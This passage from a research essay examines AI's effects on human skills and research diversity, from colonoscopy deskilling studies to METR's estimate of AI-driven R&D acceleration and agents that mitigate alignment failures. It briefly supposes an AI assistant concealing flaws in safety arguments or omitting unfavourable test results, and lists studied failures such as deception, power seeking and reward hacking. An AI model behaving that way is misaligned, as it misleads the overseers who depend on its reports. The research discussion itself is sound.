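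In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent on days when the AI was off. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This result is weaker than one from a randomized trial because more than the AI changed between autumn and winter. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program. The centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients were somewhat different. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and the reason for the examination, but they could not adjust for differences missing from the records. If they had introduced the AI only at randomly chosen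 centers, the suspension would have affected the centers with and without it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects several of the critics' further objections. The study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per patient did not fall. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

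I am also cautious because doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients even on days when the AI was on, down from 28.4 percent before it arrived. That difference could be chance. But if the AI helps doctors find adenomas, as most randomized trials suggest, I would expect the rate to have risen. Perhaps something else, such as the workload, lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials made AI look good partly because the doctors in them had become worse at finding adenomas without it.

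*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The trial counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
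| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse afterward than before. The apparent lasting gain among the less experienced doctors almost vanished once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few colonoscopies in the last period. The AI helped them while they had it but seems to have taught them little.

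The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have been less attentive because they expected help. The Norwegians had stopped using it, so any such lapse could have passed by the time they were measured. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI and may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial was fairly small, and its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, which seems fair.

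### Trials that follow people for longer

A trial of fading has to run for months, and people change in several ways during that time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate these changes by comparing people with different histories. The scores below are invented and reuse the researcher's numbers from the first section.

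| History | Claims judged correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had AI | 70 |
| Has AI for the first time today | 80 |
| Has had AI for six months | 82 |
| Had AI for six months and lost it today | 64 |

The immediate effect is 80 − 70 = 10. The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the AI, is 82 − 80 = 2. They add up to the global effect of 12, the difference between always and never having AI. Wang and Baiocchi's "skilling effect" is 64 − 70 = −6. It would be positive if the AI had taught people something.

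In many trials, including METR's, each person may use AI on some tasks but not on others. With regular users, such a trial compares 82 with AI to 64 without it and reports a gain of 18. The real gain is only 12, because using AI has lowered their unassisted result from 70 to 64.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people have AI throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates. This design keeps researchers from mistaking a change that affects everyone at once, like the Polish suspension, for an effect of AI. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 addressed how behavior changes over time. Their method assumes that the tool stays the same during the trial, which is hard to ensure now that AI companies release new models every few weeks.

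One longer study tested a task close to what alignment researchers do. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that people who checked claims with AI over several weeks did better while using it. However, their accuracy before using it did not detectably improve from one session to the next, and their accuracy on new items just after using it declined over the weeks. This pattern is worrying, but the same paper cites an experiment in which AI help left people neither better nor worse afterward.

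### Go and chess players who improved

Professional board games provide evidence on the other side. Players may not consult a computer during a serious game, so every tournament tests how well they play without AI.

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and strong programs soon became available for training. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The moves became clearly better after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties.

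This is also a before-and-after comparison, so it has some of the Polish study's weaknesses. Other things changed in those years, and part of the improvement may come from memorized openings. But Go professionals had already studied the game intensively for decades, so it is hard to think of another cause for a sudden improvement at that time.

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut et al., 2025) tested whether chess grandmasters could learn specific ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas, and kept those that were missing from human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in those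 positions, and tried new positions without its help. All four did better on the new positions. With only four players and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the lesson and how much from practice. Still, the result suggests that top experts can learn something from an AI that no person could have taught them.

These players had advantages that most AI users lack. They knew they would have to play without the programs, so they had a strong reason to understand moves as well as copy them. They could also trust what they learned, because the programs beat everyone and a player who picked up a bad idea would soon lose games.

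### How much applies to expert researchers

Most participants in the trials were new to the task, and most had AI for less than an hour at a time. We therefore can't conclude that an experienced alignment researcher who uses AI for a year would have a similar 17 percent loss.

I think the failure to learn is the effect most likely to carry over to alignment research, because even experts in a young field are often beginners at something new. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's programmers had been coding for at least seven years, and at every level of experience those without AI scored higher on average. A senior researcher is in much the same position when a new training method comes out. If an agent runs the experiments and summarizes the results, the researcher may never learn how the method tends to go wrong. The skill that suffered most in the trial was finding errors, which people need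 when they review an AI's work.

It is harder to predict whether skills will fade. Spotting a growth on a moving image depends on attention from second to second, while judging an argument can take days, and nobody has measured whether the ability to judge arguments fades. The evidence on persistence is also hard to apply to researchers. Liu's participants lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem, whereas researchers have chosen to work on problems that may take years. But longer problems give them more chances to give up, and accepting an AI's plausible answer is a form of giving up that they may not recognize. Some programmers already refuse to work without AI, even for pay.

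The larger risk may be to people who are not yet experts. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of AI use show people applying the expertise they have, but not whether anyone is acquiring it. An AI company's records could show productive senior researchers for years while its newcomers never learned enough to replace them. Fan does not claim that this is happening, only that current data could not reveal it.

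### When the tool is the thing under examination

Losing a skill matters little if the tool that replaces it is always available and always right, but even a very reliable tool may not be. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to rely less on autopilot, so that they could still fly when it failed. The crew can usually tell when an autopilot fails, but an AI's bad advice about a safety argument may sound exactly like its good advice.

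In alignment research, the question is often whether the AI can be trusted. Suppose reviewers have used an assistant for two years to find flaws in safety arguments, and then evidence appears that it conceals certain flaws. The reviewers would have to recheck the arguments it helped them approve, and the developer may have to withdraw the assistant in the meantime. They would need their own skill most when the tool had failed, after two years with little reason to practice it. This differs from relying on a calculator, which is no more likely to fail when the calculation is important.

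The reviewers could use another company's model, or an older one with a long record. This should catch many faults peculiar to one system. But models trained on similar data in similar ways may have the same faults, and if two models give different answers, somebody still has to decide which is right.

A more awkward objection is that people's unaided judgment may be too poor to be worth preserving. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers can't tell a real solution from a false one even at their best. If so, keeping them in practice wouldn't make them good enough, but it would still help them catch cruder failures, such as an assistant leaving out an unfavorable test result, which may well come first.

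Reviewers can stay in practice while still using AI. They could judge some safety arguments on their own before seeing the AI's assessment, and some of those arguments could contain planted flaws. This would take time from other work, but it would give research teams the record of unaided performance that they now lack. A team that introduced a new assistant to its reviewers on staggered dates could also estimate how the assistant affects their unaided skill, before anyone had to depend on the answer.

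## Publication and grant records: whether AI users converge

Reviewers who keep up their skills can still fail as a group if they all make the same mistakes, and most experiments so far have tested people one at a time.

Suppose five people judge whether a claim is true and the majority decides. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

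- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

That adds up to 83.7 percent. Now all five start following the same AI tool, which is right 82 percent of the time. Each person has improved by 12 points, but because they always agree, their vote is also right 82 percent of the time, slightly less often than before.

This assumes that they share every mistake. In the table, each person using the tool is still right 82 percent of the time, but they all give the tool's answer on only some of the claims, and their mistakes on the rest are unrelated.

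| Situation | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 25 right |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, unrelated mistakes | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| Tool, same answer on 10% of claims | 94.3% | 98.2% |
| Tool, same answer on 50% of claims | 88.8% | 91.0% |
| Tool, same answer on 90% of claims | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| Tool, same answer on all claims | 82.0% | 82.0% |

A group of five people is more often right with the tool unless its members share the tool's answer on more than about 88 percent of claims. For a group of 25, the limit is about 10 percent, because 25 people judging independently are almost always right as a group and so have more accuracy to lose by sharing an answer.

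Researchers don't settle questions by voting. Their mistakes are also correlated even without AI, because they read the same papers and had similar teachers, so real groups start out less accurate than the first row suggests. In the Auckland forecasting experiment, sharing a chatbot did not make the group's average forecast less accurate, perhaps because people took only part of its advice, which left their errors more varied than if they had copied it.

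Publication and grant records contain evidence on whether people who use AI end up working on the same things, though nobody can tell from them who was right.

### AI methods in 41 million papers

The largest analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published it in January 2026. According to the University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.85 times as many citations, but the range of topics shrinks by 4.63 percent and engagement between scientists falls by 22 percent.

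"Shrinks" and "falls" here describe differences between papers that used AI and papers that didn't. The 4.63 percent figure is not a decline over time in how much ground science as a whole covers, and AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total.

Hao and colleagues trained a language model to identify those papers from their titles and abstracts. It agreed well with human experts, scoring 0.875 on a scale where 1 would mean it found every AI paper and flagged no others. But a paper counts only if its title or abstract shows that the research used AI, so a biologist who talked every idea through with a chatbot and then wrote an ordinary biology paper would be in the comparison group.

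Measuring the range of topics took several steps:

1. Another language model turned each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates. Papers on similar subjects get nearby positions.
2. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field and calculated the center of the group.
3. They measured the distance from the center to the farthest paper, and called this the knowledge extent.
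4. They did the same with 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for the AI papers. A single eccentric paper can greatly change a sample's extent, but the AI papers were also spread less evenly over the available topics. They had the smaller extent in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

Engagement is how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite one another. Ten such papers could have at most 45 citations among them. If they have nine, engagement is 20 percent, and a reduction of 22 percent would leave about seven. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people build on one popular paper without taking notice of each other, and some nearly duplicate each other's work. This may matter more for catching errors than the narrower range of topics does, because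 people who don't read one another's papers can't correct them.

Much of the AI in these papers had little in common with a chat assistant. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional neural networks, which are mainly used on images. These tools don't suggest questions or argue for conclusions, but they need a lot of data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data was plentiful and had almost no relation to how influential or well funded a topic already was. A chatbot doesn't need a dataset from its user, so there is no obvious reason for the same mechanism to apply. The figures for the years since ChatGPT appeared look similar to the earlier ones, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

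It is also uncertain whether AI caused the differences, because early adopters may already have been more productive. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage in papers and citations when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher on both novelty and citations. This finding and the narrowing can both be true, because a thousand papers may each combine subjects that nobody had combined before and still resemble one another. The 2026 paper also notes that ordinary chatbot use can't be measured systematically from publication records.

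*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) addresses the effect of chatbots more directly. In 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, the range of ideas narrowed after the release of ChatGPT, and claims that something has no effect became much rarer. Much else changed in science during those years, so the timing is weak evidence that chatbots were the cause.

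The same work includes a survey that suggests how chatbots might have contributed. In it, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models that answer immediately kept producing similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced more varied ones. But none of the models proposed a null hypothesis unprompted, as people sometimes do. The scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own, so even if newer models offer more variety, people may not choose it.

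### Grant proposals

Grant proposals are better evidence than papers of which questions researchers choose, because they describe research before anyone has done it. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) covers about 5,700 confidential proposals from two large American universities, including rejected ones. It also covers 131,000 public awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the two agencies to which the universities had submitted the proposals.

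The researchers estimated AI use from vocabulary. They had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts of grants that started in 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They used the differences to estimate what share of the sentences in a newer abstract an AI had written or altered. That share rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another with an estimated share of around 10 to 15 percent.

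They also calculated each abstract's average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, again using coordinates for meaning, and ranked the abstracts from least to most distinctive. Going from fairly low AI use (the 25th percentile) to fairly high use (the 75th) was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards (for example, from the 50th percentile to the 45th) and 4 for NIH awards.

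The shift is small for any one project, but it is hard to dismiss. Qian and colleagues compared researchers with themselves, so the result doesn't just reflect conventional people using more AI. They also had AI rewrite the 2021 abstracts to check whether AI's writing style alone makes text less distinctive. The rewritten abstracts were about as distinctive as the originals, which suggests that the newer proposals differ in substance as well as style.

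Still, a researcher may write an unusual proposal alone and use AI for a routine one. The routine proposal would then show more AI use and look less distinctive, even though AI had no influence on the idea. The Times Higher Education headline, *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), describes a causal effect, but Qian and colleagues claim only a correlation.

At the NIH, the same shift toward more AI was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher and about 5 percent more publications afterward. The extra publications were not concentrated among highly cited papers. At the NSF, the shift had no clear relationship with funding or publications. Qian and colleagues speculate that NIH reviewers may favor safe projects that are sure to yield papers. If so, researchers seeking NIH funding have a good reason to use AI even if it makes the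 agency's projects more alike.

Proposals written with more AI help differed no more from the same researcher's earlier proposals than those written with less. Researchers seem to be keeping their subjects but may be moving their proposals closer to what the agency already funds.

### Different words, similar ideas

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, applicants used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within an essay and from one essay to another. Readers might therefore not notice that the ideas were converging.

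For example, two applicants might use different words to make the same point, that setbacks teach more than victories do, with one writing about "perseverance" after an injury and the other about "dogged resolve" after losing a school election. In human writing, varied words usually go with varied ideas, but Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or even reversed in AI writing.

People who rated the essays found the later ones more creative, apparently because of their wording. This held even when they considered many essays together, which should make repetition easiest to see. A reviewer who reads ten AI-assisted research proposals may likewise think they are varied.

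The before-and-after comparison can't rule out causes other than AI. In June 2023, for instance, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious college admissions, which may have changed what applicants wrote about. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. These results make it much more likely that AI at least partly caused the change.

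In an earlier experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories, some of them with story ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative and better written, especially when the writer was otherwise less creative, but those stories were more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves everyone worse off when they all make it. A meta-analysis covered in PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* found the same tendency toward similarity across many studies of ideas, designs and texts.

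This convergence depends partly on how people set up the AI. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026), experimenters repeated the story experiment but had the model write 300 plots as ten different personas, instead of using one set of instructions for all the ideas. Stories based on these plots were at least as varied as stories by people without AI. They were more varied among writers who saw one plot, but among those who saw five, the difference could have been due to chance. The paper's 2025 version calls the experiment a proof of concept because it had too few participants to settle the matter.

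Varied story ideas are useful whether or not they are correct. In research, giving a model different personas can make it produce different hypotheses, but all of them may depend on the same error from the model's training. Personas are therefore more promising for choosing questions than for checking answers.

### Who proposes the question

How much AI narrows a field's questions depends on how often people let it choose them. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million research messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. OpenAI produced the study, and automatic tools classified the messages so that nobody had to read them. About 68 percent of the scientists had sent at least three messages exploring or developing research ideas.

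智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, breaks down those messages. The scientist supplied a specific question to work on in about 35 percent, asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in 36 percent, and asked it to propose research questions in 23 percent. The remaining 6 percent fit none of these categories. Liao and colleagues add that scientists often ask the AI what to investigate while they are exploring, but usually supply the question or idea themselves once they are working out something specific.

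The 23 percent figure is a share of messages, so it doesn't show what share of these scientists' research questions AI proposes. Suppose a scientist asks for ten possible directions, picks one, and sends 30 more messages to refine it. Only one message in 31, about 3 percent, asked for a question, but the whole project came from the AI. Another scientist's request for ten directions would be counted the same way even if the scientist disliked them all and went back to an earlier plan.

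In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), another Chinese report, Liao says it is still unknown how many AI-generated ideas make it into final papers and what wider effects they have. Elisabeth Bik, a scientific integrity consultant, warns in the same report that using AI for ideas may crowd people into the same popular topics. The scientists whose messages were studied had all signed up for a free ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, though people who are keen on AI may simply be ahead of the rest in using it.

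### Starting from the AI's draft

Even people who choose their own question may let an AI write the first draft of the answer. This risks anchoring, the tendency of people's later judgments to stay close to what they saw first. If five experts start from the same draft, they may all lean in the same direction.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that resembles alignment research in that no experiment could settle the question. Thirteen climate scientists used Google's Gemini to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northward. Gemini drafted an outline, the scientists revised it, and Gemini then drafted a full report. The scientists worked through 104 versions in about 46 hours of combined time.

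In a survey afterward, four of the thirteen agreed that anchoring was a concern, three disagreed and six were neutral. Buck and colleagues summarize this as no majority concern, though more people agreed than disagreed. People are also bad at judging whether they were anchored, since someone who had noticed the effect could have corrected for it.

Of the 131 sentences in Gemini's draft of the report, 123 expressed something that remained in the final version, and only one of the 82 sentences in its outline disappeared entirely. This could mean that the draft was good, or that people seldom remove a point once it is written down. But the scientists clearly did more than polish Gemini's work, since 58 percent of the sentences in the final report had no counterpart in the draft. They also more than doubled the number of references.

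The scientists' two most important corrections are the best evidence that they kept their own judgment. They contradicted the draft's claim of "full scientific consensus" that the circulation was weakening, and they lowered from medium to low the stated confidence that human activity was responsible. Gemini had missed evidence that the currents were more stable than people used to think, and had understated a real dispute.

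A less expert group might have left the false consensus in, and if many groups had done so, their reports would have made it look more real. The thirteen had led major assessments before, but only a minority had published on these currents, so general experience may have been enough to make them suspicious. However, they also wrote the study, and it had no comparison group. A better test would give similar groups different first drafts, or none, and check whether each group's conclusions ended up closer to the draft it started from.

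### Agreeing on the truth or on a mistake

Convergence can be a sign of progress. In the 1960s, geologists gave up several rival accounts of how continents and oceans formed because measurements of the sea floor supported plate tectonics. Anyone measuring the range of their ideas at the time might have worried that it was shrinking. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that overlapping work can help science by making results easier to replicate and turn into practical solutions.

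Paper coordinates and grant rankings can't distinguish convergence on a true claim from convergence on an error. Two papers that make the same claim are close together whether the claim is true or false. With care, researchers can use such data to separate similar ideas from similar wording, as Qian and colleagues did with their rewritten abstracts. Citations and funding decisions don't establish whether a claim is true either, because they reflect the beliefs of other people in the field, who may share the error.

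The distinction affects how much confidence agreement deserves. In the earlier example, five people follow a tool that is right 82 percent of the time. If all five call a claim true, and it was as likely to be true as false beforehand, the chance that they are wrong is 18 percent. Someone who took them for independent judges, each with 82 percent accuracy, would put that chance at about 1 in 2,000.

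When everyone in a group follows the same tool, the group also loses the warning that disagreement provides. If five people judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, all five agree on only about 17 percent of claims. On the rest, at least one person dissents, which gives the others a reason to look again.

To find out which kind of convergence has occurred, someone has to compare the shared belief with something outside the group, such as a replication, a formal proof or the outcome of a forecast. Where none of these is possible, comparing people who used different models would help. If each model's users cluster around its answer, the agreement within each cluster probably comes from the model. If the users of all the models agree, their answer is more likely to be true, though the models may still share a mistake.

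### A small field that uses a few models

These studies cover very little alignment research. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, and Qian and colleagues studied two agencies that mostly fund other subjects. Any conclusion about alignment from these records is therefore an inference from fields that are much larger and mostly have better ways to find out who was right.

A small field has few people to spare for unpopular ideas. Suppose each researcher has a 1 percent chance of trying a promising but unfashionable approach. In a field of 200, the chance that nobody tries it is about 13 percent. If AI advice makes everyone's choices a little more conventional and halves each researcher's chance of trying it, the chance that nobody does rises to 37 percent. In a field of 20,000, about 100 people would still try it even at the lower rate. So a shift as modest as the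 one in the grant records might do little harm to biology but leave alignment with nobody working on a promising approach.

Reviewers may be using the same models as the researchers whose work they check. 许 reports that more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. If an alignment researcher develops an argument with one of the few leading models, and a reviewer asks the same model to look for flaws, the reviewer is less likely to find the flaws that the model missed the first time. Both would still believe that two people had checked the argument.

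The missing null hypotheses are also a concern, because much of the most useful alignment research shows that something doesn't work. For example, it might show that a training method meant to make a model honest only teaches it to sound honest. If AI assistants rarely suggest testing for no effect, researchers have to remember to do it themselves.

Some of this may be easy to fix. A researcher can ask a model for null hypotheses, and reasoning models already offer a wider range of ideas than the ones they replaced. Researchers can also write down their own questions before consulting an AI, and reviewers can use a different company's model from the author's. These steps are slower or less convenient for the individual and mostly benefit everyone else, so people may not take them unless funders and journals ask. It would be easier for authors and reviewers to name the models behind their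 main judgments. Readers could then see when five favorable reviews had all relied on one model, and give them closer to the weight of a single review.

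## Observation of AI laboratories and alignment research

Publication and grant records cover few alignment researchers, many of whom work at AI companies that publish only part of their work. Researchers at these companies use AI heavily, including models not yet available outside them. If AI assistance makes people much better at research, the effect should be easiest to see there. In 2026 METR and the companies published several measurements, though most concern research on making AI more capable.

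### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, including some data about unreleased models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

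The published estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast this number rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 points in the next year, the ratio would be 1.9. Those points are invented, but 1.9 is METR's main estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the other figures:

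| Basis | Recent progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | about 1.3 to 3 |

At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once in the spring and was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that hard to argue.

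METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that is right, progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and nobody can observe how Anthropic's research would have gone that year without AI. The 80 percent is therefore a judgment by people who saw the data, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

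Readers can't check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redacted material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and it has interpreted the company's data differently from Anthropic. In September, Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

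Even if the estimate is exactly right, it measures only how fast the models improve. Researchers could have produced that improvement by choosing better experiments or by running far more experiments of the same quality.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, who described METR's role-playing exercise with imaginary AI systems, has worked out what this might mean for research. He divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results. If researchers used to spend half their time on each, the simplest model is:

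research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. The extra code adds less and less because there isn't enough thinking to go with it.

Kwa then varied how easily code can make up for a shortage of other work. If a research project needed code and thinking in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let researchers double their thinking time, and they would have no use for more than twice the code. An eightfold increase in code suggests that the proportions are flexible, or that much of the code isn't useful. The answer stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of less extreme assumptions.

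The result depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the trial's middle estimate, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the research uplift is about 2.1. If half of the remaining code is work that people would not have done by hand and that hardly advances the research, the uplift falls to about 1.5. Researchers may also spend more time coding than is useful because agents have made it more enjoyable. Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central guess. A colleague who read his draft took these problems more seriously and objected to drawing so much from one measure.

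Ajeya Cotra, who proposed the sandwiching experiments, also works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted material. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled rate of progress and reasons backward to how much faster the researchers must be:

1. Better algorithms and more training compute both improve models. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double progress overall.
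2. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor has sped up, the labor has to be 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the previous figure.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more, perhaps 10 times the labor.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. That agreement deserves little weight. METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing, and METR's coding trials had already shown that people can badly misjudge their own speed-up. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. With a formula that Kwa borrows from another researcher, doubling the pace of research requires people to be about 3.5 times as fast instead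 of 10.

Neither calculation requires anyone's judgment to have improved. Kwa holds the thinking constant, and Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that its acceleration was mostly in engineering execution and not in research judgment. Similarly, OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

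### AI agents that repair alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how far AI can take over a piece of alignment research. In this project from Anthropic's fellowship program, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find training methods that make a small language model behave better. They worked on ten failures, each with its own benchmarks:

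- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- power seeking
- deception, or stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source does not support
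- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- concealing uncertainty

Before the work on each failure began, four agents surveyed the existing literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it before seeing any result, so that it can't adjust the explanation afterward.
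2. Another AI reads the code and rejects methods that break the rules, for example by copying the behavior of a stronger model or by using test questions as training data.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor.
4. A separate program scores the model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

The score is called "safety headroom closed", the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

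headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the headroom a method closed, meaning the gap between the model's original score and the maximum. A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half of its headroom. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark. A method that closed 80 percent of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

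The agents made steady progress on all ten failures. Their top method beat the untrained model every time on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models did better on almost every failure in longer conversations where an AI tool tried to provoke bad behavior. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Much of the success therefore depended on people having chosen good benchmarks.

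### What people contributed

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake that idea. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the processors they trained on, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours at the study's rate.

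The researchers were at a large disadvantage because they never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' best result also came from about 150 scored attempts. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with some random error, the luckiest would score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value. Testing on the unseen benchmark guards against this in comparisons with the untrained model, but the comparison with the human ideas used the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the comparison between agents and researchers as a direct contest.

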